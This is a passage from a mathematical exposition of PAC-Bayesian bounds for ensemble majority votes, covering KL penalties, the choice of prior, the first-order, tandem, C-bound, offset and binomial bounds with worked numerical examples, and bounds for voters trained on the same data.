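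The union bound requires each voter's share of the failure probability to be fixed before anyone sees the sample. Seldin points out that the bound for a single voter holds only for a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. If someone looks at the sample and then gives the largest share to the voter that did best, the bound no longer applies to that voter.

Langford proves that the $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ term is sometimes necessary, rather than an artefact of adding up failures crudely. For any prior over a finite set of voters, he constructs a learning problem on which the union bound, computed with exact binomial probabilities, fails with probability at least $\delta-\delta^2$. With $\delta=0.05$, that is 0.0475, almost all of the failure probability allowed. In his construction, each voter reads a different feature of the input, and the features are independent given the label,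 so every extra voter adds another chance of being misled. If all the voters were identical, the bound for a single voter would apply to all of them, but the union bound would be no tighter than before.

### What spreading the weight saves

In the running example, averaging the union bound over the ten chosen voters still gives a penalty of $\ln 100$, but the KL penalty is only $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ because it subtracts the posterior's entropy.

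If the learner had divided the 100 voters into ten groups of ten before seeing any data, and then used the data to pick a group, a union bound over the ten fixed Gibbs classifiers would add a penalty of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. That equals the KL penalty, but the learner in the running example did not have to fix any groups. It could have chosen any of about 17 trillion sets of ten voters, and a union bound over all of these would add 30.5. The theorem covers all of them at once, with a KL penalty of 2.30 for whichever set is chosen, plus the technical term of 4.15.

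This reduction is possible because the sets overlap. Two sets with nine voters in common have nearly the same Gibbs error, so a sample that is misleading about one is usually misleading about the other. The union bound adds the probabilities of these failures as if they never occurred together. The change-of-measure inequality replaces them with a single event, defined by an average over the prior.

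More generally, suppose the posterior is the prior restricted to some set $A$ of voters and rescaled to sum to one. Each voter in $A$ then has $\rho(h)=\pi(h)/\pi(A)$, and the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\ln\frac{1}{\pi(A)}.$$

The bound's penalty for moving all the weight onto a set of voters depends only on the set's total prior weight, provided the voters in it keep their relative prior weights. A set of a billion voters with a total prior weight of 0.1 incurs the same penalty as a single voter with a prior weight of 0.1.

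### Memorising coin flips

An extreme case shows what goes wrong when the prior depends on the sample. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs, and each example's label is a fresh coin flip, independent of the input. The voters are all possible labelings of the inputs, and each has a true error of exactly 50 percent. The sample has $n=1{,}000$ examples, almost certainly with no input repeated, so many labelings match all 1,000 labels and have an empirical error of zero.

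A careless learner looks at the sample, picks one labeling that fits, and puts all the weight on it in both the posterior and the prior. The KL penalty is then zero. With $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives

$$g\le 1-\exp\Big(-\frac{0+7.143}{1000}\Big)\approx 0.0071.$$

The learner claims to have certified an error of at most 0.7 percent, but the true error is 50 percent. The bound may fail on one sample in twenty, but this trick makes it fail on practically every sample.

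The proof fails at the step that exchanges the average over the prior with the average over samples. This exchange is valid only if the voters stay fixed while the sample varies. Here, the prior changes with each sample to select a voter that makes no mistakes on that sample. With a sample error of 0 and a true error of 0.5, this voter has $f(h,S)=1{,}000\,\mathrm{kl}(0\|0.5)=1{,}000\ln 2$, so $Z(S)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{f(h,S)}]$ is $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The theorem requires the mean of $Z(S)$ over samples to be at most $2\sqrt n\approx 63$.

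The other steps of the proof still hold. If the learner put the actual value, $2^{1000}$, into the bound in place of $2\sqrt n$, the limit would be 0.501, which is correct. The careless calculation removes $1{,}000\ln 2$ from the KL penalty without accounting for the same amount reappearing in $Z$.

Now suppose the learner fixes a uniform prior over all labelings before seeing the sample. Each example rules out half of the labelings that fitted so far, so a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of them fit all 1,000. If the posterior is the prior restricted to these, the penalty is $\ln 2^{1000}=1{,}000\ln 2\approx 693.1$, and

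$$g\le 1-\exp\Big(-\frac{693.1+7.1}{1000}\Big)\approx 0.504.$$

The learner has made no mistakes on 1,000 examples, but the bound correctly gives no guarantee that it will do better than a coin flip on new ones. The labelings that fit the examples still have $e^{f}=2^{1000}$, but their combined prior weight is $2^{-1000}$, so together they add only 1 to $Z$.

Spreading the weight is essential here because a posterior concentrated on one labeling that fits the sample would have a penalty of a trillion times $\ln 2$, making the error bound practically 1. The sample determines only 1,000 of the trillion labels, but choosing a single labeling adds $\ln 2$ to the penalty for every label, including those the sample doesn't determine.

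Seldin gives a version in which there is something to learn, where the task is to predict from a student's ID whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample consists of $n$ random draws with replacement, and the voters are all possible mappings from IDs to answers. A learner can memorise the students in the sample but can only guess for the rest, who make up at least half of the total, so the expected error is at least 25 percent. For a single mapping, the union bound in its square-root form gives a limit above 0.83. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound does better with a posterior spread over all mappings that fit the sample. With $n=1{,}000$, a typical sample contains about 787 different students, so the penalty is about $787\ln 2\approx 546$ and the limit is 0.42. This is well above the true Gibbs error of about 0.30, but it does reflect the birthdays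 the learner has memorised.

### A prior that nobody has to believe

In Bayesian inference, a prior assigns a plausibility to each hypothesis before the data arrive, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior. The PAC-Bayesian prior $\pi$ is only a device for proving a bound. Langford puts the word in quotation marks for this reason, and McAllester describes the guarantee as "independent of the truth of the prior". The theorem assumes no relation between $\pi$ and the distribution $D$ that produces the examples.

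A poor prior only loosens the bound. The table shows how much the bound loosens in the running example under various priors, assuming the learner had fixed the prior in advance and still ended up with the same ten voters. Where a prior favours certain voters, the remaining weight is split equally among the others.

| Prior over the 100 voters | KL penalty | Limit on the Gibbs error |
|---|---|---|
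| Half the weight on the ten voters later chosen | 0.69 | 0.142 |
| Uniform | 2.30 | 0.146 |
| Half the weight on ten other voters | 2.89 | 0.148 |
| 99.9 percent of the weight on one other voter | 9.20 | 0.163 |
| No weight on one of the ten voters later chosen | infinite | 1 |

A prior that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong voter raises the limit only from 0.146 to 0.163. Giving a voter zero prior weight is the only mistake that data cannot correct. Bayesian inference has the same problem, because Bayes' rule never gives weight to a hypothesis that started with none.

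Each row of the table gives a valid bound if the learner chose that prior in advance, but the learner may not pick the best row after seeing the sample. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a valid way to consider several priors, which is to fix a list of them in advance and divide $\delta$ among them, as with the values of $C$ in Catoni's bound. Equal shares for five priors would add $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ to the numerator. The best prior in the table would then contribute $0.69+1.61=2.30$, exactly as much as the uniform prior contributes on its own, so considering all five would not improve the bound here.

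Seldin notes that the posterior that minimises a PAC-Bayesian bound depends on the loss function, unlike the Bayesian posterior, and that the two are usually different. Since the theorem covers all posteriors, a Bayesian can still use it to certify weights obtained by Bayes' rule.

A prior can be useless as a belief and still work well for dividing the chance of failure among the voters, and this difference can matter for accuracy as well as for certification. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs problems where the assumed model is wrong and Bayesian classification stays worse than the best available voter by a fixed margin, however large the sample. With the same prior, picking the voter with the lowest union bound gives an error rate that approaches the best voter's.

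### Uniform priors and informed ones

For an ensemble of $M$ voters, the usual prior is uniform. The KL penalty is then $\ln M-H(\rho)$, which is at most $\ln M$, or about 6.91 for 1,000 voters. A better prior can't reduce the penalty by more than that, so with a few hundred voters and many thousands of examples, the choice among sensible priors hardly matters.

The prior matters a great deal when the set of voters is huge. No uniform distribution exists over an infinite list, so some voters must get less weight than others. Seldin's example is the set of all binary decision trees, with $2^{2^d}$ trees of depth $d$ by his count. His prior gives depth $d$ a total weight of $2^{-(d+1)}$ and divides it equally among the trees of that depth. The penalty for choosing a particular tree is then $(2^d+d+1)\ln 2$. If a tree makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, the union bound limits its error to 1.1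 percent at depth 3 and 51 percent at depth 10. The deeper tree can have 1,024 leaves, more than one for each example, so it could fit the examples perfectly even if their labels were random.

Langford describes a general recipe of this kind. Before seeing the data, one chooses a language for describing voters and gives each voter the prior weight $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the length of its description in bits. The language must make clear where each description ends, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Each extra bit adds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the penalty. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) applies the idea to neural networks, with a prior that favours networks with short compressed descriptions.

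Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) show in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, including the kl form, the best achievable limit depends only on how the voters' empirical errors are distributed under the prior. The prior needs enough weight on voters that turn out to do well, and a low average error does not make up for a lack of such weight. One of their examples uses a sample of 500 and two voters, one perfect on the sample and one wrong half the time. A uniform prior over the two has an average error of 25 percent but gives a limit of 0.062. A prior with all its weight on a voter with an error of 10 percent gives 0.155, because the posterior can't put weight on any other voter.

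This result also explains why the uniform prior over all labelings is useless for real problems. Under that prior, the number of mistakes on 1,000 different inputs has the same distribution whatever the labels are. The best bound on the error rate is therefore the same for labels set by coin flips as for labels that follow a simple rule, and it is never below one half. A bound can certify that something has been learned only if the prior favours some labelings before the data arrive and the data then match those labelings.

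The weight needed on good voters can be tiny and still hard to reach. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a sample of 60,000 examples, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To certify an error of 1.5 percent using a version of Catoni's bound with $\delta=0.035$, the prior must put a weight of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on classifiers with a training error below 1.65 percent. Random guessing achieves such a low error with probability below $10^{-50000}$. Even if the prior could start from images sorted perfectly into 20 clusters, with only each cluster's digit left to guess, it would give good classifiers a weight of just $1.9\times10^{-20}$. If the images were sorted into the ten digits, with only which group is which digit left to guess, the weight would be $2.8\times10^{-7}$, which is enough.

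In principle, the prior may use any knowledge of the distribution $D$ as long as it does not use the sample, as *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out. The ideal prior of this kind would be as close as possible to the posteriors the learner is likely to choose. But $D$ is unknown, and *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) gives an example in which even the best such prior leaves a standard bound vacuous. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) notes that the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples on which the errors are counted, so other examples may help to shape it.

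Like the prior, the voters must be fixed before the data. If 100 decision trees were grown on the sample, even a uniform prior over them depends on the sample, because it gives all its weight to classifiers chosen using that sample. Germain and colleagues call this an "apparent contradiction" in applying the theory to voters built from the data. Equal prior weights do not resolve it for a bagged ensemble or a random forest.

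## From the average voter's error to the vote's error

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem limits the Gibbs error, but the classifier people actually use is the vote. The classical way to get from one to the other starts from a simple fact: a vote can be wrong only if voters with at least half of the weight are wrong. If the correct label has more than half of the weight, no other label can match it. Let $W$ be the total weight of the voters that err on an example. Then

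$$W(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\mathbb{1}(h(X)\neq Y)\big],\qquad L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le \mathbb{P}\big(W\ge \tfrac12\big).$$

With two labels, the two sides of the inequality differ only in how they treat ties, but with more labels the right side can be larger. If the correct label has 40 percent of the weight and two wrong labels have 30 percent each, the vote is right, but the right side counts an error. Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues (2015) show in *On Generalizing the C-Bound to the Multiclass and Multi-label Settings* that the vote is certain to be wrong only when the correct label's share falls below one over the number of labels. On the letter-recognition data, which has 26 labels, the vote can be right or wrong when that share is between 1/26 and 1/2.

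We don't know the distribution of $W$, so we bound the probability that it reaches one half using a few error rates that we can estimate. This probability is the average of a step function that is 0 when $W$ is below one half and 1 otherwise. Any curve that never dips below the step function has an average at least as large, and some of these curves have averages that are easy to compute. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) first derived their bound this way in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*.

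### Twice the Gibbs error

The simplest such curve is the straight line $2W$. It is at least 1 whenever $W$ is at least one half, and it is never negative. The average of $W$ over examples is the Gibbs error $g$, because it makes no difference whether we average over voters or over examples first. Hence

$$L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le\mathbb{P}\big(W\ge\tfrac12\big)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_D[W]=2g.$$

The second inequality is Markov's, which also appears in the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The resulting bound is the *first-order bound*. It was already old enough in 2002 for Langford and Shawe-Taylor to call it "the folk theorem", according to *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Wu, Masegosa and colleagues, 2021).

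In the running example, the Gibbs error of 0.10 was measured on a sample, so we double the upper limit on the true Gibbs error, 0.146. This gives a first-order bound of $2\times0.146=0.292$ on the vote's error. If 0.10 were the true Gibbs error, the bound would be $2\times0.10=0.20$.

The vote's error reaches twice the Gibbs error only when $W$ is always 0 or 1/2. For example, if five of ten equally weighted voters err on a fifth of the inputs, no voter errs on the rest, and every tie goes to the wrong label, the Gibbs error is 0.10 and the vote's error is 0.20. An odd number $M$ of equally weighted voters cannot tie, so the ratio is at most $2M/(M+1)$. For three voters that is 1.5, the ratio in the earlier example where each voter errs on 20 percent of inputs and the vote on 30 percent.

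Real ensembles are usually far from this worst case because most wrong votes fall on examples that the majority vote gets right. In the running example, only 240 of the 1,000 wrong votes fall on the 40 examples that the majority vote gets wrong. The other 760 are outvoted, but they still contribute 0.152 of the average voter's error of 0.20.

The first-order bound is therefore small only when the average voter is good. For the perfect vote described earlier, where slightly less than half of the weight is wrong on each input, the bound is almost 1. It also doesn't depend on whether voters make different mistakes, so minimising it tends to put the weight on a few of the best voters.

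### Pairs of voters that err together

The parabola $4W^2$ counts outvoted mistakes less heavily than the line because it is lower for small $W$, and it still reaches 1 at $W = 1/2$. When one of ten equally weighted voters errs, the line gives 0.20 and the parabola 0.04. When six err, the line gives 1.20 and the parabola 1.44, so the parabola is worse on examples where many voters err together.

On a given example, $W^2$ is the chance that two voters drawn independently from the posterior both err, so its average over examples is the tandem loss, written $t$ here:

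$$t=\mathbb{E}_D[W^2]=\mathbb{P}\big(h(X)\neq Y\text{ and }h'(X)\neq Y\big),\qquad L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le 4t.$$

This is the *second-order bound*, or tandem bound, of Masegosa and colleagues. It holds for any number of labels. If the running example's figures are the true rates, the bound is $4\times0.03=0.12$.

The tandem loss is at least $g^2$, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average, and at most $g$, because two voters can both err only if the first one does. The second-order bound is therefore at most twice the first-order bound. In the worst case for the first-order bound, where $W$ is always 0 or one half, both bounds are exact.

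When there are only two labels, the tandem loss has another form. Draw two voters, and consider the ways in which the first can err. Either the second errs as well, which has probability $t$, or the second is right. In the latter case they disagree, and by symmetry the first is the wrong one in half of all disagreements. If $d$ is the probability of disagreement, then

$$g=t+\tfrac12 d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le 4g-2d.$$

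In the running example, $d=2(0.10-0.03)=0.14$, and the bound is again 0.12. This form is useful because we can measure disagreement without the correct labels, so a large set of unlabelled inputs can help to estimate it. It fails with three or more labels, because two voters can disagree while both are wrong. Then $g-d/2$ can be smaller than the tandem loss, and the formula could give a number below the vote's true error.

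### Why the KL penalty doubles

The inequality $L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le4t$ is an oracle bound, so we still have to estimate $t$ from data. Germain and colleagues do this by treating each pair of voters as a single voter. For the tandem loss, a pair errs on an example when both voters err. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem applies to any fixed set of voters, including this set of pairs.

The prior over pairs draws both members independently from $\pi$, and the posterior draws both from $\rho$. The logarithm turns the products of probabilities into sums:

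$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho^2\|\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}_{h,h'\sim\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(h)\rho(h')}{\pi(h)\pi(h')}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(h')}{\pi(h')}\Big]=2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi).$$

With $\hat t$ for the empirical tandem loss, the theorem then says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat t\,\|\,t)\le\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

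The KL penalty doubles, but the sample size and the technical term stay the same, even though there are now 10,000 possible pairs instead of 100 voters. In the running example, the right side is $(4.61+7.14)/1{,}000\approx0.01175$, and the largest $t$ that satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(0.03\|t)\le0.01175$ is 0.0638. Multiplying this by four gives a bound of 0.255 on the vote's error.

Sampling uncertainty adds more to this bound than to the first-order one because the factor of 4 multiplies any uncertainty in $t$. It raises the tandem bound by 0.135, from 0.12 to 0.255, and the first-order bound by 0.092. The tandem bound is still smaller here because it starts 0.08 lower. The tandem loss is also the smaller error rate, so its estimate usually improves faster with more data.

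For choosing weights, Masegosa and colleagues use the PAC-Bayes-$\lambda$ form of the same bound, which is easier to minimise:

$$L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le4\left(\frac{\hat t}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,n}\right).$$

With the best value of $\lambda$, about 0.58, the bound is 0.283 in the running example. After choosing the weights, the learner can return to the binary kl bound and report its value, 0.255.

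The form with disagreement needs an upper limit on $g$ and a lower limit on $d$, each of which may fail with probability $\delta/2$. The limit on $d$ has the doubled penalty because it also concerns pairs. If the running example has two labels, its 1,000 examples alone show that $g$ is at most 0.148 and $d$ is at least 0.091, which bounds the vote's error by 0.41. A million unlabelled inputs with the same rate of disagreement would raise the lower limit on $d$ to 0.138 and reduce the bound to 0.32. Even if we knew $d$ exactly, the bound would be 0.30, still above the tandem bound, because this form multiplies the uncertainty in the Gibbs error by four.

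As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect the disagreement form to give the tighter bound only if the number of unlabelled inputs exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. The members of a useful ensemble disagree often, so the estimate of $d$ improves only at the slow rate, whereas the estimate of a small tandem loss can improve at close to the fast rate.

### The C-bound

Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues published a sharper inequality fourteen years before the second-order bound, in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* (2006). This inequality, now called the *C-bound*, uses both the mean and the variance of $W$ and can be close to zero even when the Gibbs error is close to one half.

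It rests on the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality, which limits how often a random quantity $Z$ exceeds its mean by $a>0$ or more:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]\ge a\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{a^2+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Take $Z=W$, whose mean is $g$ and whose variance is $t-g^2$. For the vote to err, $W$ must exceed its mean by at least $a=\frac12-g$, which is positive as long as $g<\frac12$. Substituting and simplifying the denominator gives the C-bound in its tandem form:

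$$L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le\frac{t-g^2}{(\frac12-g)^2+t-g^2}=\frac{t-g^2}{t-g+\frac14}.$$

With the running example's figures as true rates, this is $0.02/0.18\approx0.111$.

Germain and colleagues prefer to write the bound in terms of the vote's *margin*, which for two labels is the weight of the correct voters minus the weight of the wrong ones, $M=1-2W$. The vote errs when the margin is zero or negative, with ties counted as errors. The mean of the margin is $1-2g$ and the mean of its square is $1-2d$, so

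$$L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le1-\frac{(\mathbb{E}[M])^2}{\mathbb{E}[M^2]}=1-\frac{(1-2g)^2}{1-2d}.$$

In the running example, that is again $1-0.8^2/0.72\approx0.111$. It is easier to see in this form that the bound falls when the average voter improves, and also when the voters disagree more at the same average error. A learner may therefore accept somewhat weaker voters if they disagree enough to make up for it, though disagreement is limited because $d$ is at most $2g(1-g)$.

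The tandem form also works with more than two labels, but it is looser there because it treats every $W$ of one half or more as an error. Laviolette and colleagues avoid this slack by redefining the margin as the weight of the correct label minus the largest weight of any other label. In the example with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, this margin is 0.10, so the example correctly counts as a success. The same proof gives the same formula, but the maximum over labels in the new margin makes the bound much harder to minimise.

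The C-bound is never larger than the second-order bound when both are oracle bounds, but it can be much larger when computed from data because of its denominator. In the margin form, we must replace $g$ by an upper limit, which makes the numerator of the fraction smaller, and $d$ by a lower limit, which makes the denominator larger. Both changes increase the bound.

Uncertainty in $g$ and $d$ loosens the bound most for weak voters, because the numerator and denominator are both small. If $g=0.45$ and $d=0.49$, the fraction is $0.01/0.02$ and the C-bound is 0.50. If we can only establish from the data that $g\le0.47$ and $d\ge0.47$, the fraction becomes $0.0036/0.06$ and the bound rises to 0.94, so an uncertainty of two percentage points in each rate makes it practically useless. In the running example, the limits of 0.148 for $g$ and 0.091 for $d$ give a C-bound of 0.394, well above the first-order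 bound.

Germain and colleagues reduce this loss by bounding both rates together. When two voters classify an example, both are wrong, both are right, or they disagree. A version of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem covers these three outcomes at once, which avoids combining two separate worst cases. But the bound still contains the ratio, which also makes it awkward to minimise over the weights.

### An offset instead of a denominator

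Wu and colleagues kept the strength of the C-bound without its ratio of estimated quantities. They shift the parabola. For any number $\mu<\frac12$, the curve $(W-\mu)^2/(\frac12-\mu)^2$ is zero at $\mu$, reaches 1 at one half and keeps rising, so it never dips below the step. Taking its average gives

$$L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[(W-\mu)^2]}{(\frac12-\mu)^2}=\frac{t-2\mu g+\mu^2}{(\frac12-\mu)^2}.$$

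The denominator now contains only $\mu$, a number that the learner picks. With $\mu=0$, this is the second-order bound. The best choice is

$$\mu^*=\frac{\frac12g-t}{\frac12-g},$$

and substituting it gives back the C-bound exactly. In the running example, $\mu^*=0.02/0.40=0.05$, and the bound is $0.0225/0.2025\approx0.111$.

The next table shows what each curve adds for the examples in the running example. The bottom row averages over all 1,000 of them.

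| Weight of erring voters, $W$ | Examples | Does the vote err? | $2W$ | $4W^2$ | Parabola with $\mu=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 260 | no | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 100 | no | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 100 | no | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.309 |
| 0.6 | 40 | yes | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.494 |
| Average | | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.111 |

The shifted parabola adds a little on the 500 examples where no voter errs, and adds more than the other curves do on the examples where six voters err. It makes up for this by adding less on the examples where one, two or three voters err.

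No bound based only on the same two rates can be lower than 0.111. Germain and colleagues prove that when disagreement is at least as large as the Gibbs error, some distribution of the margin has the same mean and mean square and a vote error equal to the C-bound. In this case, exactly half of the weight is in error on 11.1 percent of examples, and exactly 5 percent is in error on the rest. The Gibbs error is 0.10 and the tandem loss is 0.03, as in the running example, but the vote errs on 11.1 percent of examples if ties count as errors. A bound closer to the actual 4 percent would have to use more information about $W$ than these two averages.

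To use the offset bound on data, we need an upper limit on $t$ and a limit on $g$, and $\delta$ has to cover the chance that either fails. We use the lower limit on $g$ when $\mu$ is positive, because a larger $g$ then makes the bound smaller, and the upper limit when $\mu$ is negative. The learner can choose $\mu$ after seeing the sample without weakening the guarantee, because the inequality holds with certainty for every $\mu$ and only the estimates of $t$ and $g$ are random.

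The table below shows how the four bounds change with sample size if the empirical error rates, the KL penalty of $\ln10$ and $\delta=0.05$ stay the same. All values come from inverting the binary kl. The C-bound column uses separate limits on the Gibbs error and the disagreement, and so assumes two labels.

| Examples | First-order | Tandem | C-bound | Offset, with the best $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
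| 1,000 | 0.292 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.260 |
| 10,000 | 0.229 | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.159 |
| 100,000 | 0.209 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| True rates known | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The offset solves the estimation problem, since the bound that uses it is lower than the C-bound at every sample size in the table. But it beats the simpler tandem bound only with a lot of data. With 1,000 examples, the tandem loss could be as high as 0.065 and the Gibbs error as low as 0.063. The best offset is then zero, which gives the tandem bound with a slightly worse confidence term. With 100,000 examples, the limits are 0.033 and 0.095, the best $\mu$ is 0.036, and the offset lowers the bound by more than the second estimate raises it.

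Wu and colleagues also give a version that estimates the numerator in one go. For a pair of voters, they define a tandem loss with an offset,

$$\big(\mathbb{1}(h(X)\neq Y)-\mu\big)\big(\mathbb{1}(h'(X)\neq Y)-\mu\big),$$

whose average is the numerator of the bound. This loss takes three values instead of two and can be negative, so the binary kl no longer suits it. They derive a different inequality, PAC-Bayes-Bennett, which is tight when the loss varies little from example to example. The inequality has parameters of its own, which require a union bound over a fixed list, as $C$ does in Catoni's bound. In their experiments, that union bound was the main reason why this version gave looser bounds than the tandem bound, although the weights it chose were often more accurate.

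### Which oracle bound is smallest

Among the first-order, second-order and C-bounds, the order depends on a single comparison. Assume that the Gibbs error is below one half. The second-order bound $4t$ is smaller than the first-order bound $2g$ exactly when $t<g/2$. Wu and colleagues show by a short calculation that the C-bound is below $2g$ under the same condition. Since the C-bound is never above $4t$, only two orders are possible:

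$$t\le\tfrac12g:\quad \text{C-bound}\le4t\le2g,\qquad\qquad t\ge\tfrac12g:\quad 2g\le\text{C-bound}\le4t.$$

All three bounds are equal when $t=g/2$. With two labels, $t=g-d/2$, so the condition $t\le g/2$ is the same as $g\le d$. Bastian and colleagues state the ordering in terms of $g$ and $d$. The C-bound is the smallest if the voters disagree at least as often as the average voter errs, and otherwise the first-order bound is the smallest. With more labels, the safe comparison is between the tandem loss $t$ and $g/2$, because two voters can disagree when both are wrong.

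The table illustrates the range with ten equally weighted voters whose average error is 0.10. In the second row, their errors overlap as in the running example. In the last row, each voter errs on a different tenth of the inputs.

| Errors of the ten voters | Tandem loss | Disagreement | Vote's error | First-order | Tandem | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
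| Running example | 0.030 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.111 |
| Independent | 0.019 | 0.162 | below 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Disjoint | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

For identical voters, errors never cancel and $t=g$, so the second-order bound is twice the first-order bound, the highest possible ratio between the two. For $M$ voters with disjoint errors, each wrong on a share $1/M$ of the inputs, $W$ is always $1/M$. The first-order bound is then $2/M$, the second-order bound is $4/M^2$, and the C-bound is zero because $W$ has no variance.

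Independent errors show the largest difference between the two second-order approaches. If $M$ equally weighted voters err independently at the same rate $g$, then

$$t=g^2+\frac{g(1-g)}{M}.$$

As $M$ grows, the second-order bound approaches $4g^2$, while the C-bound goes to zero. For 1,000 independent voters that are each wrong 40 percent of the time, the first-order bound is 0.80, the second-order bound is 0.64 and the C-bound is 0.023. The second-order bound stays high because $4W^2$ is about 0.64 when $W$ is close to 0.4, even though $W$ almost never reaches one half. The shifted parabola used for the C-bound can have its zero near 0.4, so it is small where $W$ usually falls. Germain and colleagues show that the C-bound goes to zero even without full independence, provided that the covariance between the errors of different voters is zero or negative on average and no single voter keeps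 a large share of the weight.

### Drawing more than two voters

The first-order bound draws one voter and the second-order bound draws two. The *binomial bound*, from work by Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon in 2009 and Lacasse and others in 2010, draws $N$ voters independently from the posterior and asks how often at least half of them err:

$$b_N=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\sum_{j=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nj W^j(1-W)^{N-j}\right],\qquad L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le2b_N.$$

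The factor of 2 arises because, when the full vote errs, $W$ is at least one half, so the probability that at least half of the $N$ drawn voters err is also at least one half. When $N=1$, $b_N$ is the Gibbs error, and this gives the first-order bound. When $N$ is large, the sampled vote almost always agrees with the full vote, so $b_N$ approaches the full vote's error rate, apart from ties.

By the same argument as for pairs, the divergence between the posterior and prior over groups of $N$ voters is $N\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$. Bastian and colleagues note that a larger $N$ therefore loosens the PAC-Bayesian bound on $b_N$, even though it brings $b_N$ closer to the vote's error. In the running example, an intermediate $N$ gives the best compromise.

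| Voters drawn, $N$ | $2b_N$ with true rates known | KL penalty | Bound from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 2.30 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 6.91 | 0.229 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 16.12 | 0.208 |
| 21 | 0.072 | 48.35 | 0.266 |

The learner must fix $N$ in advance or split $\delta$ among several candidates. With $N=7$, the binomial bound is 0.208, lower than any of the other bounds at this sample size. The posterior is close to the prior here, so the KL penalty stays small even when multiplied by seven. If the ten voters had come from a much larger family and the penalty were 20, with the same errors on the sample, the binomial bound with $N=7$ would be 0.488, the tandem bound 0.453 and the first-order bound 0.368. Once the weights have moved that far from the prior, 1,000 examples are too few to show that the voters' mistakes cancel, and doubling the Gibbs error gives the best guarantee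 of the three.

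## Voters and priors trained on the same data

All the bounds computed so far assume that nobody used the sample to build the voters. Few useful ensembles meet this condition, because decision trees and neural networks get their accuracy from training. Suppose we grow a forest of 100 trees on bootstrap samples drawn from 1,000 examples, and each tree fits its own training examples perfectly but has a true error of 0.20. A typical tree trains on about 632 of the 1,000 examples and errs on about a fifth of the other 368, so its error over the whole sample is only about 0.07. With that figure and equal weights, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives a bound of 0.11 on the Gibbs error, well below the true value of 0.20.

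To get a valid bound, we count each voter's errors only on examples it did not train on. Different voters can leave out different examples, so every example can still help train part of the ensemble. For trained voters, "no validation set" therefore means that we don't withhold any examples from the whole ensemble, although each voter still has a small validation set of its own.

### A separate split for each voter

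Thiemann and colleagues proved a bound for ensembles built this way. For each voter $h$, the learner divides the sample into a training part and an evaluation part $S_h$. In their version, every voter trains on $r$ randomly chosen examples and is evaluated on the remaining $n-r$. The parts of different voters may overlap in any way, but the learner must choose them without looking at the examples. Otherwise it could put the hard examples in the training parts and keep the easy ones for evaluation.

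Masegosa and colleagues state the rule for evaluation parts of unequal size, which is to replace $n$ by the size of the smallest one, $n_{\min}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(h,S_h)]\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(h)]\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n_{\min}}}{\delta}}{n_{\min}}.$$

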